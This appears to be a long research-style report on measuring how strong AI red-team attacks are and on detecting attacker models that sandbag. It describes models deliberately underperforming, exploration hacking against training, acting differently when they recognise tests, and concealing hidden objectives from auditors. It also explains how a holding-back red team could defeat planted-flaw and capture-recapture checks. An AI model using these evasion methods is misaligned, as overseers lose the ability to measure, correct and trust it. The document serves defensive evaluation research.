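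Overstating the risk in a safety test can hide danger later. If the company changes its safeguard, tests the attack on new cases and finds that its success rate has dropped from 42% to 30%, it may credit the new safeguard with a drop that occurred only because the attack had been lucky on the earlier cases. Evaluators may also have discarded a version of the attack that works better on most cases because it was unlucky on those 50.

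The remedy is to set some cases aside before tuning begins and use them only for the final score. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on easier hacking challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final evaluation. They also blocked websites that contained the solutions so the model couldn't look them up. Wei and colleagues kept 36 of their 90 usable practice challenges for testing, but they appear to have picked each method's best setting from its results on those same 36, so their gain of more than 40% may be a little high.

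Once evaluators have used held-out cases to make a decision, such as going back to improve the attack after a disappointing final score, they need a new set for the next final score. The exception is when the attacker could rehearse on the same case it will later attack. Tuning on that case is then realistic, and the higher score is the right one.

### From a first attempt to a reported result

This invented example shows these steps in order. A company wants to know how often a hostile coding model could get a harmful change past its safeguard, and has $40,000 to find out. It writes the adversary specification and prepares 200 programming tasks, then randomly assigns 100 to development, 40 to choosing between attacks and 60 to the final score. Each of the first attempts is limited to one million tokens, which cost $1.

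| Step | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released model with plain instructions | $100 | 2% |
| Helpful-only version, with software faults fixed | $300 | 12% |
| Twenty versions of the instructions, examples and tools | $2,000 | 22% |
| Limit raised to 3, 10 and then 30 million tokens | $4,300 | 28%, 31%, 32% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations of attacks | $8,700 | 42% |
| Attack plans from security experts | $12,000 | 50% |
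| Best three attacks compared on the 40 selection tasks | $3,600 | 45% for the winner |
| Winner run five times on each of the 60 final tasks | $9,000 | 41% |

Most of the first model's failures were refusals, so the 2% is weak evidence about the safeguard. The success rate then levelled off at about 32% as the token limit rose, but if the company had stopped there, it would have missed the gains from fine-tuning and expert plans. It kept the limit at 30 million tokens for the later steps because a better attacker may use time that a worse one wasted. Fixing faulty software first also saves the company from paying for thousands of long attempts that could never have worked.

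The company should report the 41% from the final tasks. The 50% came from tasks on which it had tuned the attack, so some of the difference is probably overfitting. With only 60 tasks, the margin of error could be as large as 12 points either way. If at least one of the five attempts succeeded on 38 of the 60 tasks, the company should also report that 63%, for readers worried about an attacker who can try more than once.

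The figures mean little without a description of how the company got them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation method is really a claim about one test set-up. The company should report that the attacker was a helpful-only model, fine-tuned on attacks and working from experts' plans, with 30 million tokens for each attempt. It should also list what it didn't try, such as reinforcement learning or a second group of experts, who might have found a better plan.

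## Can an attacker model that holds back be found out?

The 41% in that example is a fair estimate only if the model was trying. A model that withheld its best attack would have produced a lower figure, however much the company spent on tokens and experts. The company might not have noticed, because deliberate failure can look just like any of several unintentional problems.

### Five causes of one low score

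Suppose a red-team model defeats a safeguard in 5% of its attempts. It may simply be unable to do better.

An attacker model that holds back may also be refusing the task. Open refusals are easy to count, but a model can instead refuse by giving a bad answer. In the tests for *Exploration Hacking*, some models knowingly gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous biology to avoid revealing harmful information.

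The developer may have restricted the model. In June 2026 the software developer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to Anthropic's account of new measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests to develop frontier language models. According to a change log in the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), dated two days after release, the original text described the first version of these measures. An evaluator who gave a model restricted in this way a machine-learning task could have mistaken the restriction for a lack of skill.

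Or the model may behave better than it would elsewhere because it suspects that someone is testing its conduct. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that suspicion can also make a model behave badly, because it thinks nothing it does in a simulation has consequences.

The last cause is strategic sandbagging, in which the model holds back to avoid what a high score would lead to. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that a model has a reason to do this only if it believes that it is being evaluated and that a high score might have bad consequences.

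An evaluator can separate some of these causes by removing them one at a time. Using a helpful-only version of the model removes open refusals, and the developer can lift its own restrictions. A more realistic setting may make the model less suspicious. Inability and sandbagging are much harder to tell apart, because a good sandbagger fails the way a weaker model would.

### Why an attacker might hold back

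If a red-team model defeats a safeguard, engineers will study the attack and block it. A model that wanted to get past the same safeguard later would therefore do better to hide its best attack. If the company then came to trust the safeguard, staff might also give the model more freedom. *Exploration Hacking* similarly argues that a model might hide its skill as a monitor because developers could use that skill to detect its misalignment or restrict it.

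An attacker model that holds back can do so on only part of an attack. In the payroll example, it could write malicious emails as well as anyone but never telephone the help desk.

In an experiment close to this situation, *Exploration Hacking* asked models to assess different versions of a harmful-content filter and gave them the persona of someone who sees AI safety measures as obstacles to progress. Most models either ignored the persona and answered honestly or adopted it and underperformed. Models can evidently act on such a motive when given one, but the experiment doesn't show that any of them already had it.

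### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether each was an evaluation. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best. All three developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may be too low for current models.

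This measures what models can do when asked. It doesn't show how often they consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer. It also assumes that they reply honestly, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is untested.

Evidence that models recognize evaluations without being prompted comes from their written reasoning and their internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites developers' reports of both. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. Readings of internal activity suggested recognition of an evaluation in about 26% of problems on a software engineering benchmark and 16% on a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

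A model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model noticed fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often. OpenAI has described training runs in which a model reasoned so elaborately about how it would be graded that researchers struggled to say whether it thought it was in an evaluation.

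It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on what it did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which saying "this is a test" had little effect on reasoning models, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models often behaved more safely when they said they were being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

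Unlike the models in most of these studies, a red-team model has usually been told to attack, so it hardly needs to work out that it is in a test. The more important questions are whether it reasons about what will happen to the safeguard afterwards and whether it has a preference about that outcome.

### Have models held back in practice?

Models have held back in invented scenarios. In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. It was deceptive less often than the earlier model o3, and the goals that testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was.

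Searches of newer models' ordinary test results have found little sign of sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an audit of 500 transcripts from biological and chemical weapons tests and 300 from hacking tests. A grader model scored each transcript for sandbagging on a ten-point scale, and none scored above one.

With samples of that size, the audit is fairly good evidence that obvious sandbagging was rare. It is much weaker evidence about skilful sandbagging, which leaves nothing odd in the transcript. Anthropic also found that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

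OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Readers should weigh that absence against the evidence that the model can recognize tests and against the limits of monitoring.

A model may also try to underperform and not succeed. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts that gave models a reason to score low, and most of the models that scored low reasoned about protecting their own capabilities. But on a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini said it would underperform far more often than it did, a gap of 78 points. That model is old, and a stronger one would probably make this mistake less often.

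The case that matters most to a red team is one in which a model that nobody has given a goal or a persona decides on its own to keep quiet about the best attack in order to protect a future opportunity. This case remains hypothetical, as none of the tests described here has found such a model. The rest of this section covers methods that might find one.

### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen an action that the model never takes. In exploration hacking, a model exploits this by deliberately changing what it tries during training in order to influence what it learns.

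The algorithm used in *Exploration Hacking* makes this easy to see. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward for the group) / spread of rewards in the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from its rewards.

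A model has to be very consistent to hold back in this way. If it slips 1% of the time, 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 successes for training to reinforce. This may be why instructions alone weren't enough in one experiment. A model with 14 billion parameters, told to underperform at writing code for graphics chips, returned to its normal level within 100 training steps. When the same model had been trained to underperform, it stayed well below that level for more than 500 steps.

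They also built models that held back only when they saw signs of a safety test. One passed about 65% of coding checks normally and about 20% when the signs were present, and reinforcement learning hardly changed the lower figure. On biology questions, another model improved in ordinary use during training but got worse when it saw signs of a test.

Models were less able to resist training when tasks gave partial credit, because even when no attempt fully succeeded, some earned more reward than others. Someone training a red-team model could therefore reward each completed stage of an attack as well as final success.

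According to the study, a model would have to do five things without help: realise that it is in training, be inclined to think strategically about that, work out a strategy, act on it, and keep acting on it until the training ends. Current models can do several of these when prompted. When instructions supplied both the reasoning and a strategy, accuracy on biology questions fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that learned only that they were in training mostly answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers out of caution.

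The study concludes that current models don't do this spontaneously, but one of its own results makes that conclusion less reassuring. When 12 models had to learn about their training by reading files, a grader model classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking with the fullest information and 17.9% with the least. Many models reasoned about the training without then underperforming, which reduces the danger, but nobody had told them to look for a reason to hold back.

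### The auditing game

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether investigators could tell sandbagging models from benign ones. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that held back and three that were benign. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models held back, and on which of five kinds of task: general reasoning, coding, hacking, graduate-level science and noughts and crosses.

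Each sandbagging model was password-locked and had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it. The benign models could score no more than five points below the models they came from, but the red team could give them odd, harmless behaviors, such as switching languages partway through their reasoning. The rules barred the red team from training its models against detectors that read internal activity.

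The blue team had the five models' weights and transcripts, and a small model it knew to be honest. It didn't know how the red team had trained the five models and couldn't compare them with one another. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train each model on up to 16 correct demonstrations per task from a stronger model.

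To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that each benign model was. It also had to give the referee clear evidence. The table shows the team's overall confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
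| Oak | Held back on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two and a half correct answers on average. After the first phase, the blue team reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence to meet the 90% rule, but it was still wrong about all three benign models in that phase.

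Even the one early success was partly luck. The blue team correctly suspected that Oak was holding back on hacking, but with only 75% confidence, and it was 92% confident that Oak was holding back on general reasoning, which was false.

A model that lacks ability can easily look like it is sandbagging, as Yew did. Yew was a copy of the small honest model, with extra layers that made it larger but no more capable. The blue team expected a model of that size to do better, and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. They didn't recognise Yew as the small honest model, even though they had that model for comparison as an example of honest weakness.

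The blue team had done better in an easier trial game. In 40 person-hours it caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. The benign models in that game had no odd habits, and the red team had made only a token effort. An evaluator who tested only on easy cases would have been much more confident in the detectors.

### Comparing results and reading transcripts

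A model that writes excellent programs but fails at simple hacking looks suspicious, but honest models have uneven abilities too. In the auditing game, the small honest model scored 97% at noughts and crosses, which was surprisingly high compared with much larger models. A model that holds back broadly, as Cedar did, may show no suspicious unevenness.

Reading the transcripts produced no usable evidence against Cedar and raised many false alarms about benign models. Changing the prompts worked no better. Some seemingly unrelated prompts, such as Bible verses, improved benign models as much as sandbagging ones.

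*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested a method that psychologists use to catch people who feign memory loss. Someone who can't answer 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only ten right almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small models that the researchers told to underperform didn't consistently avoid the right answers, so the method missed them. It also wouldn't suit most attacks, because they have no score expected from guessing to compare against.

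*Propensities Please* describes a better comparison. The researchers give Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the same data-analysis questions with and without a note that high scores will count as a sign that it could sabotage research. The model's ability is the same in both conditions, so inability can't explain a consistent gap in scores. An evaluator could test a red-team model similarly by telling it in half the runs that engineers will block any attack that works. A gap between the two sets of runs would be a warning sign, though the note might also make an honest model more cautious. Not finding one would be weak reassurance, since a model that distrusted the evaluator could hold back in every run.

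### Reading internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one associated with lying. Probes were the best method in the first phase of the auditing game. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also raised false alarms on harmless habits and failed to catch Oak. The blue team couldn't tell which readings to trust and largely ignored them.

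Later work supports the blue team's caution. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fail at school mathematics whenever a marker announced an audit. A probe separated these models from the original perfectly, but it also flagged 99% of the examples from models that had received harmless extra training, so it was detecting the extra training rather than the sandbagging. To correct for this, the researchers trained probes on harmless models as well. These probes met the researchers' standard in only one or two of five new training runs, depending on how many kinds of harmless model they included.

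The same study shows why a detector's success against one sandbagging model proves little. A detector that compared the text of answers with and without the marker worked almost perfectly at first, scoring 0.978 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Soopal and colleagues then revised the sandbagging model twice in response to what the detector had picked up. The detector's score fell to 0.560, close to chance, though the model still failed almost every question when the marker was present. They didn't adapt the model to their other detectors, so the results for those detectors are probably optimistic.

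They also found that eight other models they had built to sandbag did so under one set of instructions but not under those used to test the detectors. A detector that finds no sandbagging in such a test is correct. Anyone who reports how well a detector works should therefore first confirm that the model was sandbagging during that test.

Anthropic has used a newer tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. On an early version of Mythos 5.1, its translations suggested that the model sometimes thought it was in a test without saying so. In one case the model claimed to have run a simulation, but the translation read "never actually ran it in the session". In principle, the tool could reveal that a model knows of a better attack and is leaving it out. So far, though, Anthropic has applied it mainly to transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, where such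 an omission is least likely to appear.

### Adding noise

Another way to detect a model that is holding back is to make small random changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. These changes normally make a model worse, but one that is holding back may get better. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) explains that the noise can disrupt whatever makes the model underperform while leaving much of its ability intact. The method requires access to the weights but no correct answers supplied in advance, which is an advantage when testing attacks.

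The results are mixed. In *Exploration Hacking*, moderate noise temporarily improved the scores of the models that held back, and only reduced them when the same models had no reason to. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried noise on Cedar and Oak and calculated an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were holding back and 1.04 where they weren't. That difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to judge a single model by. The ratio also tends to exceed one by luck, because it uses the best of several results. If a model's true accuracy is 50% at ten noise levels and chance moves each result by about five points, the best will typically be around 58%, a ratio of more than 1.15. Repeating the test at each level reduces this error, but this is slow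 when a single attack takes hours.

### Training on correct demonstrations

Training was the most successful method in the auditing game. Cedar's scores improved sharply after a single demonstration, which persuaded the blue team that Cedar was sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking task. Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards and raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

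That jump exposes a weakness in the method. The password had raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the improvement didn't come from ability Oak had been hiding. The demonstration must have taught it something new, or helped it in a way that would have helped an honest model too. The effect was even clearer in noughts and crosses, where most models improved to nearly 100% after one demonstration. Their opponent always replied the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves they had seen.

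Benign models also improved on harder tasks. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions after training, so the blue team kept suspecting it, and the small honest model gained ten points on general reasoning. A jump in score therefore shows that the earlier score underestimated what the model can do with a little training, but it doesn't show why. An evaluator can rule out simple copying by testing the model on cases that differ from the demonstration, but an honest model may still have learned a general skill.

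The training also has to match the circumstances in which the model holds back. Training Cedar on one task usually improved it on others, but Oak, which held back only on hacking, got no better at hacking after training on other tasks. Soopal and colleagues trained a sandbagging model on 50 correct solutions without the audit marker, and its accuracy with the marker fell from 4% to 1%. In *Exploration Hacking*, half of the biology demonstrations included the cue that signaled a test, and the hidden ability came back within ten training steps.

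The demonstrations needn't come from a stronger model. For coding, the researchers used successful answers from a model with four billion parameters, less than a third the size of the one holding back. The larger model's performance returned to normal in 80 to 100 training steps. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from a weaker model often failed to bring out hidden ability, so using only successful answers may have made the difference.

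Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize removing sandbagging over detecting it. This suits a red team well, because an evaluator can train every attacker on demonstrations without first identifying which ones hold back. If two of 100 attacker models hold back, and a detector catches both but also flags one in ten of the others, only two of about 12 alarms will be real.

### From trained sandbaggers to real ones

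The models that hid their ability in these experiments had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters and had been trained to do so. For the strongest current models, the only evidence comes from searches like Anthropic's, where nobody knows whether the model is in fact holding back, so nobody can tell what the search missed.

A model that holds back on its own initiative might be easier to catch than one trained to do so. It would have to decide when to fail and how badly, and it might do some of that reasoning where a monitor could read it. The models in *Exploration Hacking* reasoned openly about underperforming, and monitors caught them reliably, even when shown only the final answers. Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about it, because the red team had trained the behaviour in directly. Taylor and colleagues think this may have made them harder to catch than today's models would be.

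A model with a goal might also be harder to catch than Cedar, which couldn't change its behaviour when the blue team changed methods. Such a model could attack well whenever it suspected that someone was checking for sandbagging, and it could perform well during training and hold back again afterwards. Password-locked models can't be used to estimate how often these strategies would work, because they have no goal to protect.

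If investigators with full access to the weights couldn't distinguish a sandbagging model from an honest weak one, they have no good reason to expect success against a more capable model that adapts to them. Training on demonstrations did succeed, but that result is less certain to hold for such a model, and it depends on having the right kind of demonstration. In the payroll example, training the model on successful emails would improve its emails. But if none of the evaluators had thought of telephoning the help desk, they would have no such call to train it on, and the model could keep leaving the call out of its attacks.

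## How can an evaluator tell from the exercise itself that the red team was weak?

The sandbagging detectors examine the attacking model, but an evaluator can also look at what the red team did, including what it found, how long it took and what it left untried. These checks work for people as well as AI models. Most come from software engineers who wanted to know how many bugs their testers had missed. The engineers assumed their testers were honest, so a red team that holds back on purpose can evade all of these checks.

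### Planted weaknesses

The most direct check is to hide some flaws in the system and count how many the red team finds. Suppose a company plants 10 weaknesses, and the red team finds 4 of them plus 6 that nobody planted. It found 40% of the planted ones. If it also found 40% of the others, there are 6 / 0.4 = 15 of those, and 9 are still unfound. In general:

estimated unplanted weaknesses = unplanted weaknesses found × number planted / planted weaknesses found

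The share of planted flaws a team finds gives a correct estimate of how many natural flaws it missed only if both kinds are equally hard to find. If a team finds 4 of 10 planted flaws and 6 natural ones, but finds natural flaws half as often as planted ones, there are about 30 natural flaws and it has missed 24. The estimate is also rough when there are few planted flaws. A team that finds 4 out of 10 could have a long-run rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so even if both kinds are equally hard to find, the total number of natural flaws could be anywhere from about 8 to 49.

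*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces this use of planted bugs to a proposal by Mills in 1972. Programmers had already borrowed the practice from an air-defence radar system, where it kept operators alert during long shifts. It can also keep a red team alert, because a team that knows there is something to find has a reason to keep looking. But the paper cites engineers who argued in 1984 that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones. If so, the method overestimates the testers' ability and underestimates the number of real bugs.

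A recent contest shows how large this error could be. In August 2025, seven teams' AI systems searched real open-source software for vulnerabilities without human help in the final of a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and 18 that nobody had planted. The formula gives 18 × 63 / 54 = 21 unplanted vulnerabilities in total, but it is very hard to believe that only three remained undiscovered in 54 million lines of code.

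*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives details that help to explain the 86%. In some of the challenges, the systems had to examine a recent change to a program. The changes with planted vulnerabilities were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without any ran from 3,200 lines to over a million, so a system looking for a planted flaw had far less code to read. The 86% also combines the results of seven systems, which makes it a poor measure of any one of them.

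Organisers must also know exactly how many flaws they planted. DARPA first reported 70 and later corrected the total to 63. With 70, the formula would have given about five undiscovered vulnerabilities instead of three.

Real flaws that have already been found and fixed are better to plant than invented ones. Briand and colleagues studied documents in which the experimenters had put back mistakes the writers had really made. If the attacker is an AI model, though, its training data may have included descriptions of a published flaw. DARPA's organisers avoided this problem by writing most of their vulnerabilities by hand, modelled on old ones. A company could instead use flaws from its own unpublished records. It should plant them in a copy of the system or keep a careful list of them, because engineers have sometimes forgotten to remove planted flaws.

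A plant can also show which strategy a red team is neglecting, which may be more useful than an estimate of the total. In the payroll example, the company could tell one help-desk clerk to give a new password to anyone who asks. If the red team never finds the clerk, it probably isn't making phone calls. This test needs only one plant and no assumptions about how hard the other flaws are to find.

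A red team that holds back can pass if it recognises the plants. Suppose it reports all 10 plants but only 2 of the 15 natural flaws. The formula then gives an estimate of 2 natural flaws in total, which implies that the red team found them all. The company can check how recognisable its plants are by giving a mixed list of planted and natural flaws to people who don't know which is which. If they can pick out the planted ones, the red team probably can too.

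### A model with a hidden objective

When auditors search an AI model for bad behaviour, the planted weakness can be inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which four human teams investigated a model that the researchers had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it.

The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. As *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to hide that it was doing so. An auditor might therefore see the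 model add chocolate to a recipe for no obvious reason, and would have to work out what this had in common with its other odd habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, because the result is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, since they now know the answer.

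AI auditors can repeat a game as often as the researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to AI agents. An agent working alone solved the game only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so these figures may be somewhat inflated. Another of their agents, which searched more broadly, found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had planted in test models.

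How the researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as the auditor's skill. In the original game, having the model continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, instead of answering as the assistant, revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a copy of the game from a different model, with somewhat different training, the same technique revealed almost nothing. An evaluator who had used only the copy would have rated any auditor who relied on this technique much lower.

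*AuditBench* measures this effect on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of inventing citations. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations, and all then received one of two kinds of training not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and made up to ten guesses at the behaviour. Its average success rate across the tools it could use was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If a red team had found six natural flaws, the first rate would imply a total of about 12 and the second about 27.

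The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best current models, so both rates are probably out of date, but the advice that follows from them still applies. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour most resembles a natural flaw, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recommend testing auditors on many kinds. They also warn that all of their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves traces in the model.

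An AI auditor that plans to hold back can easily pass published auditing games. The models in *AuditBench* are public, so a later AI model may have read about them. It could solve those games to earn the evaluator's trust, then deliberately overlook the problems in its developer's next model.

### Two teams searching separately

An evaluator can use capture–recapture instead of planting flaws if two teams search the same system without seeing each other's work. The method comes from biologists who estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch.

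Say that team A finds 12 weaknesses, team B finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. Team B found 4 of A's 12, or a third. If B also found a third of all the weaknesses, its 10 are a third of 30. The two teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different weaknesses, so 12 remain unseen. As a formula:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Briand and colleagues credit Basin with introducing a second tester to software testing in 1973, in place of planted bugs. Engineers later applied the method to inspections, in which several people look for mistakes in a document or program. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the first such use to 1992.

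The estimate is too low when the same weaknesses are easy for both teams to find. Imagine a system with 40 weaknesses. Both teams trained on the same course, which covered 20 of them well, so each team has an 80% chance of finding each of those and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 20. On average, each team finds 18 weaknesses and 13 are on both lists, which gives an estimate of 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so the evaluator concludes that two remain, when there are actually 17.

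Two copies of one AI model are an extreme case of shared training. If neither tries a telephone call, the estimate leaves out every weakness that only a call would expose. A model from another developer is a better second team, and people are probably better still, since models from different developers may share much of their training text.

Teams that specialise cause the opposite error. If one team only sends emails and the other only makes calls, they may have no findings in common, and the formula then divides by zero. Statisticians often use a corrected version that avoids this:

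estimated total = (found by A + 1) × (found by B + 1) / (found by both + 1) − 1

The correction can mislead badly when one team finds nothing. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper on working with AI tools, applies it to two reviewers, one of whom found no defects while the other found 12. The formula gives an estimated total of 1 × 13 / 1 − 1 = 12, which implies that the second reviewer found every defect. But when one reviewer finds nothing, the formula always returns the other's count, so the estimate gives no information about what the other reviewer missed.

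### How accurate the estimates were

Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on documents with a known number of defects. In two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, software professionals had looked for defects in descriptions of planned software, such as the requirements for a cash machine. Each document contained 15 to 29 defects, and six to eight people had read each version. Briand and colleagues formed every possible group of two or more of these readers, estimated the number of defects from each group's findings, and compared the estimate with the true number.

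The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers. With three inspectors, the best of the steadier methods typically fell 27% short. Some other methods came closer on average but sometimes gave estimates that were far too high. With four or more inspectors, the most accurate methods were generally those that allow some defects to be harder to find than others, and the researchers recommended one of these.

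In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults. They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience. A company that has run many red-team exercises, and later learned what each one missed, could correct its estimates in a similar way. Few companies have such records for AI safeguards, though, and Briand and colleagues had limited success when they used earlier inspections to correct their own estimates.

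An evaluator with only two red teams should therefore treat an estimate of 12 unseen weaknesses as more likely too low than too high. A large estimate still means the search was incomplete, but a small one may only mean that the teams think alike.

Ordinary laziness has little effect on this check. If team B reports a random half of its findings, it will report about 5 weaknesses, 2 of them also on A's list, and the estimate is still 12 × 5 / 2 = 30. The evaluator can also see that B reported very little. Selective reporting is more dangerous because it can lower the estimate. If B reports only the 4 obvious weaknesses that any competent team would find, all 4 will also be on A's list. The estimate then falls to 12 × 4 / 4 = 12, and A appears to have found everything.

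### Findings against effort

Software companies also track how quickly testers find new bugs. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) describes how the computer maker Tandem used test data to predict how many defects remained and whether a product was ready to ship. An evaluator can likewise plot a red team's findings, but against hours worked or tokens used rather than dates, since a week with few findings may only mean that the team worked less.

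For example, a red team might find 8 new weaknesses in its first hundred hours, 4 in the second hundred, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth. If the number keeps halving, the team will find about one more however long it continues. If it had found 8, 7, 8 and 7 instead, the evaluator would know that the team had stopped far too early.

As with token budgets, a flat curve is evidence only about the methods the team tried. The team that found 8, 4, 2 and 1 may have tried only email attacks. Evaluators should draw a separate curve for each kind of attack, and suspect that the red team was weak if there is only one curve.

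Automated software testers use a related calculation to decide when to stop. They count how many of their discoveries have turned up only once, because a search that keeps producing one-off discoveries has probably missed others. The chance that the next attempt will reveal something new is roughly:

discoveries seen exactly once / total attempts

If a red-team model makes 500 attempts and finds 20 different weaknesses, 5 of them only once, the next attempt has about a 1% chance of finding a new one. Another 500 attempts would probably find a few more. This calculation assumes that attempts resemble random draws, but a good attacker learns from each failure and changes its approach. Even in automated testing, users can't assume that such estimates are reliable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking them on artificial programs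 for which researchers know the right answer, since nobody can work it out for real programs.

A red team that holds back can produce any curve it likes by choosing when to report its findings. It could find 15 weaknesses in the first week, report them over a month in weekly batches of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and withhold a 16th. Automatically recording every attempt makes this harder, but a model can still avoid making the attempts that would have succeeded.

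### No successes in 300 attempts

Sometimes the red team finds nothing, so there is nothing to plot or compare. The evaluator can still calculate how high the success rate could be. If a strategy succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

upper limit on the success rate = 3 / *n*

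By the statistical rule of three, if a strategy fails all 300 times it is tried, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%.

A limit of 1% may not be low enough if the attacker can keep trying, because a strategy that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would require 30,000 failed attempts by the red team.

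The attempts also have to be independent. If a model attacks each of 10 tasks 30 times, and whether it succeeds depends almost entirely on the task, the evaluator has about 10 observations instead of 300, and the limit is about 26%. Spreading the same 300 attempts over more tasks would give a much lower limit.

Testing many strategies raises the limit too. If the red team tries 20 strategies 300 times each and every attempt fails, the evaluator can be 95% confident in a limit of about 1% for any single strategy, but a limit that holds for all 20 at once is about 2% at the same confidence. The rule doesn't cover strategies the team never tried.

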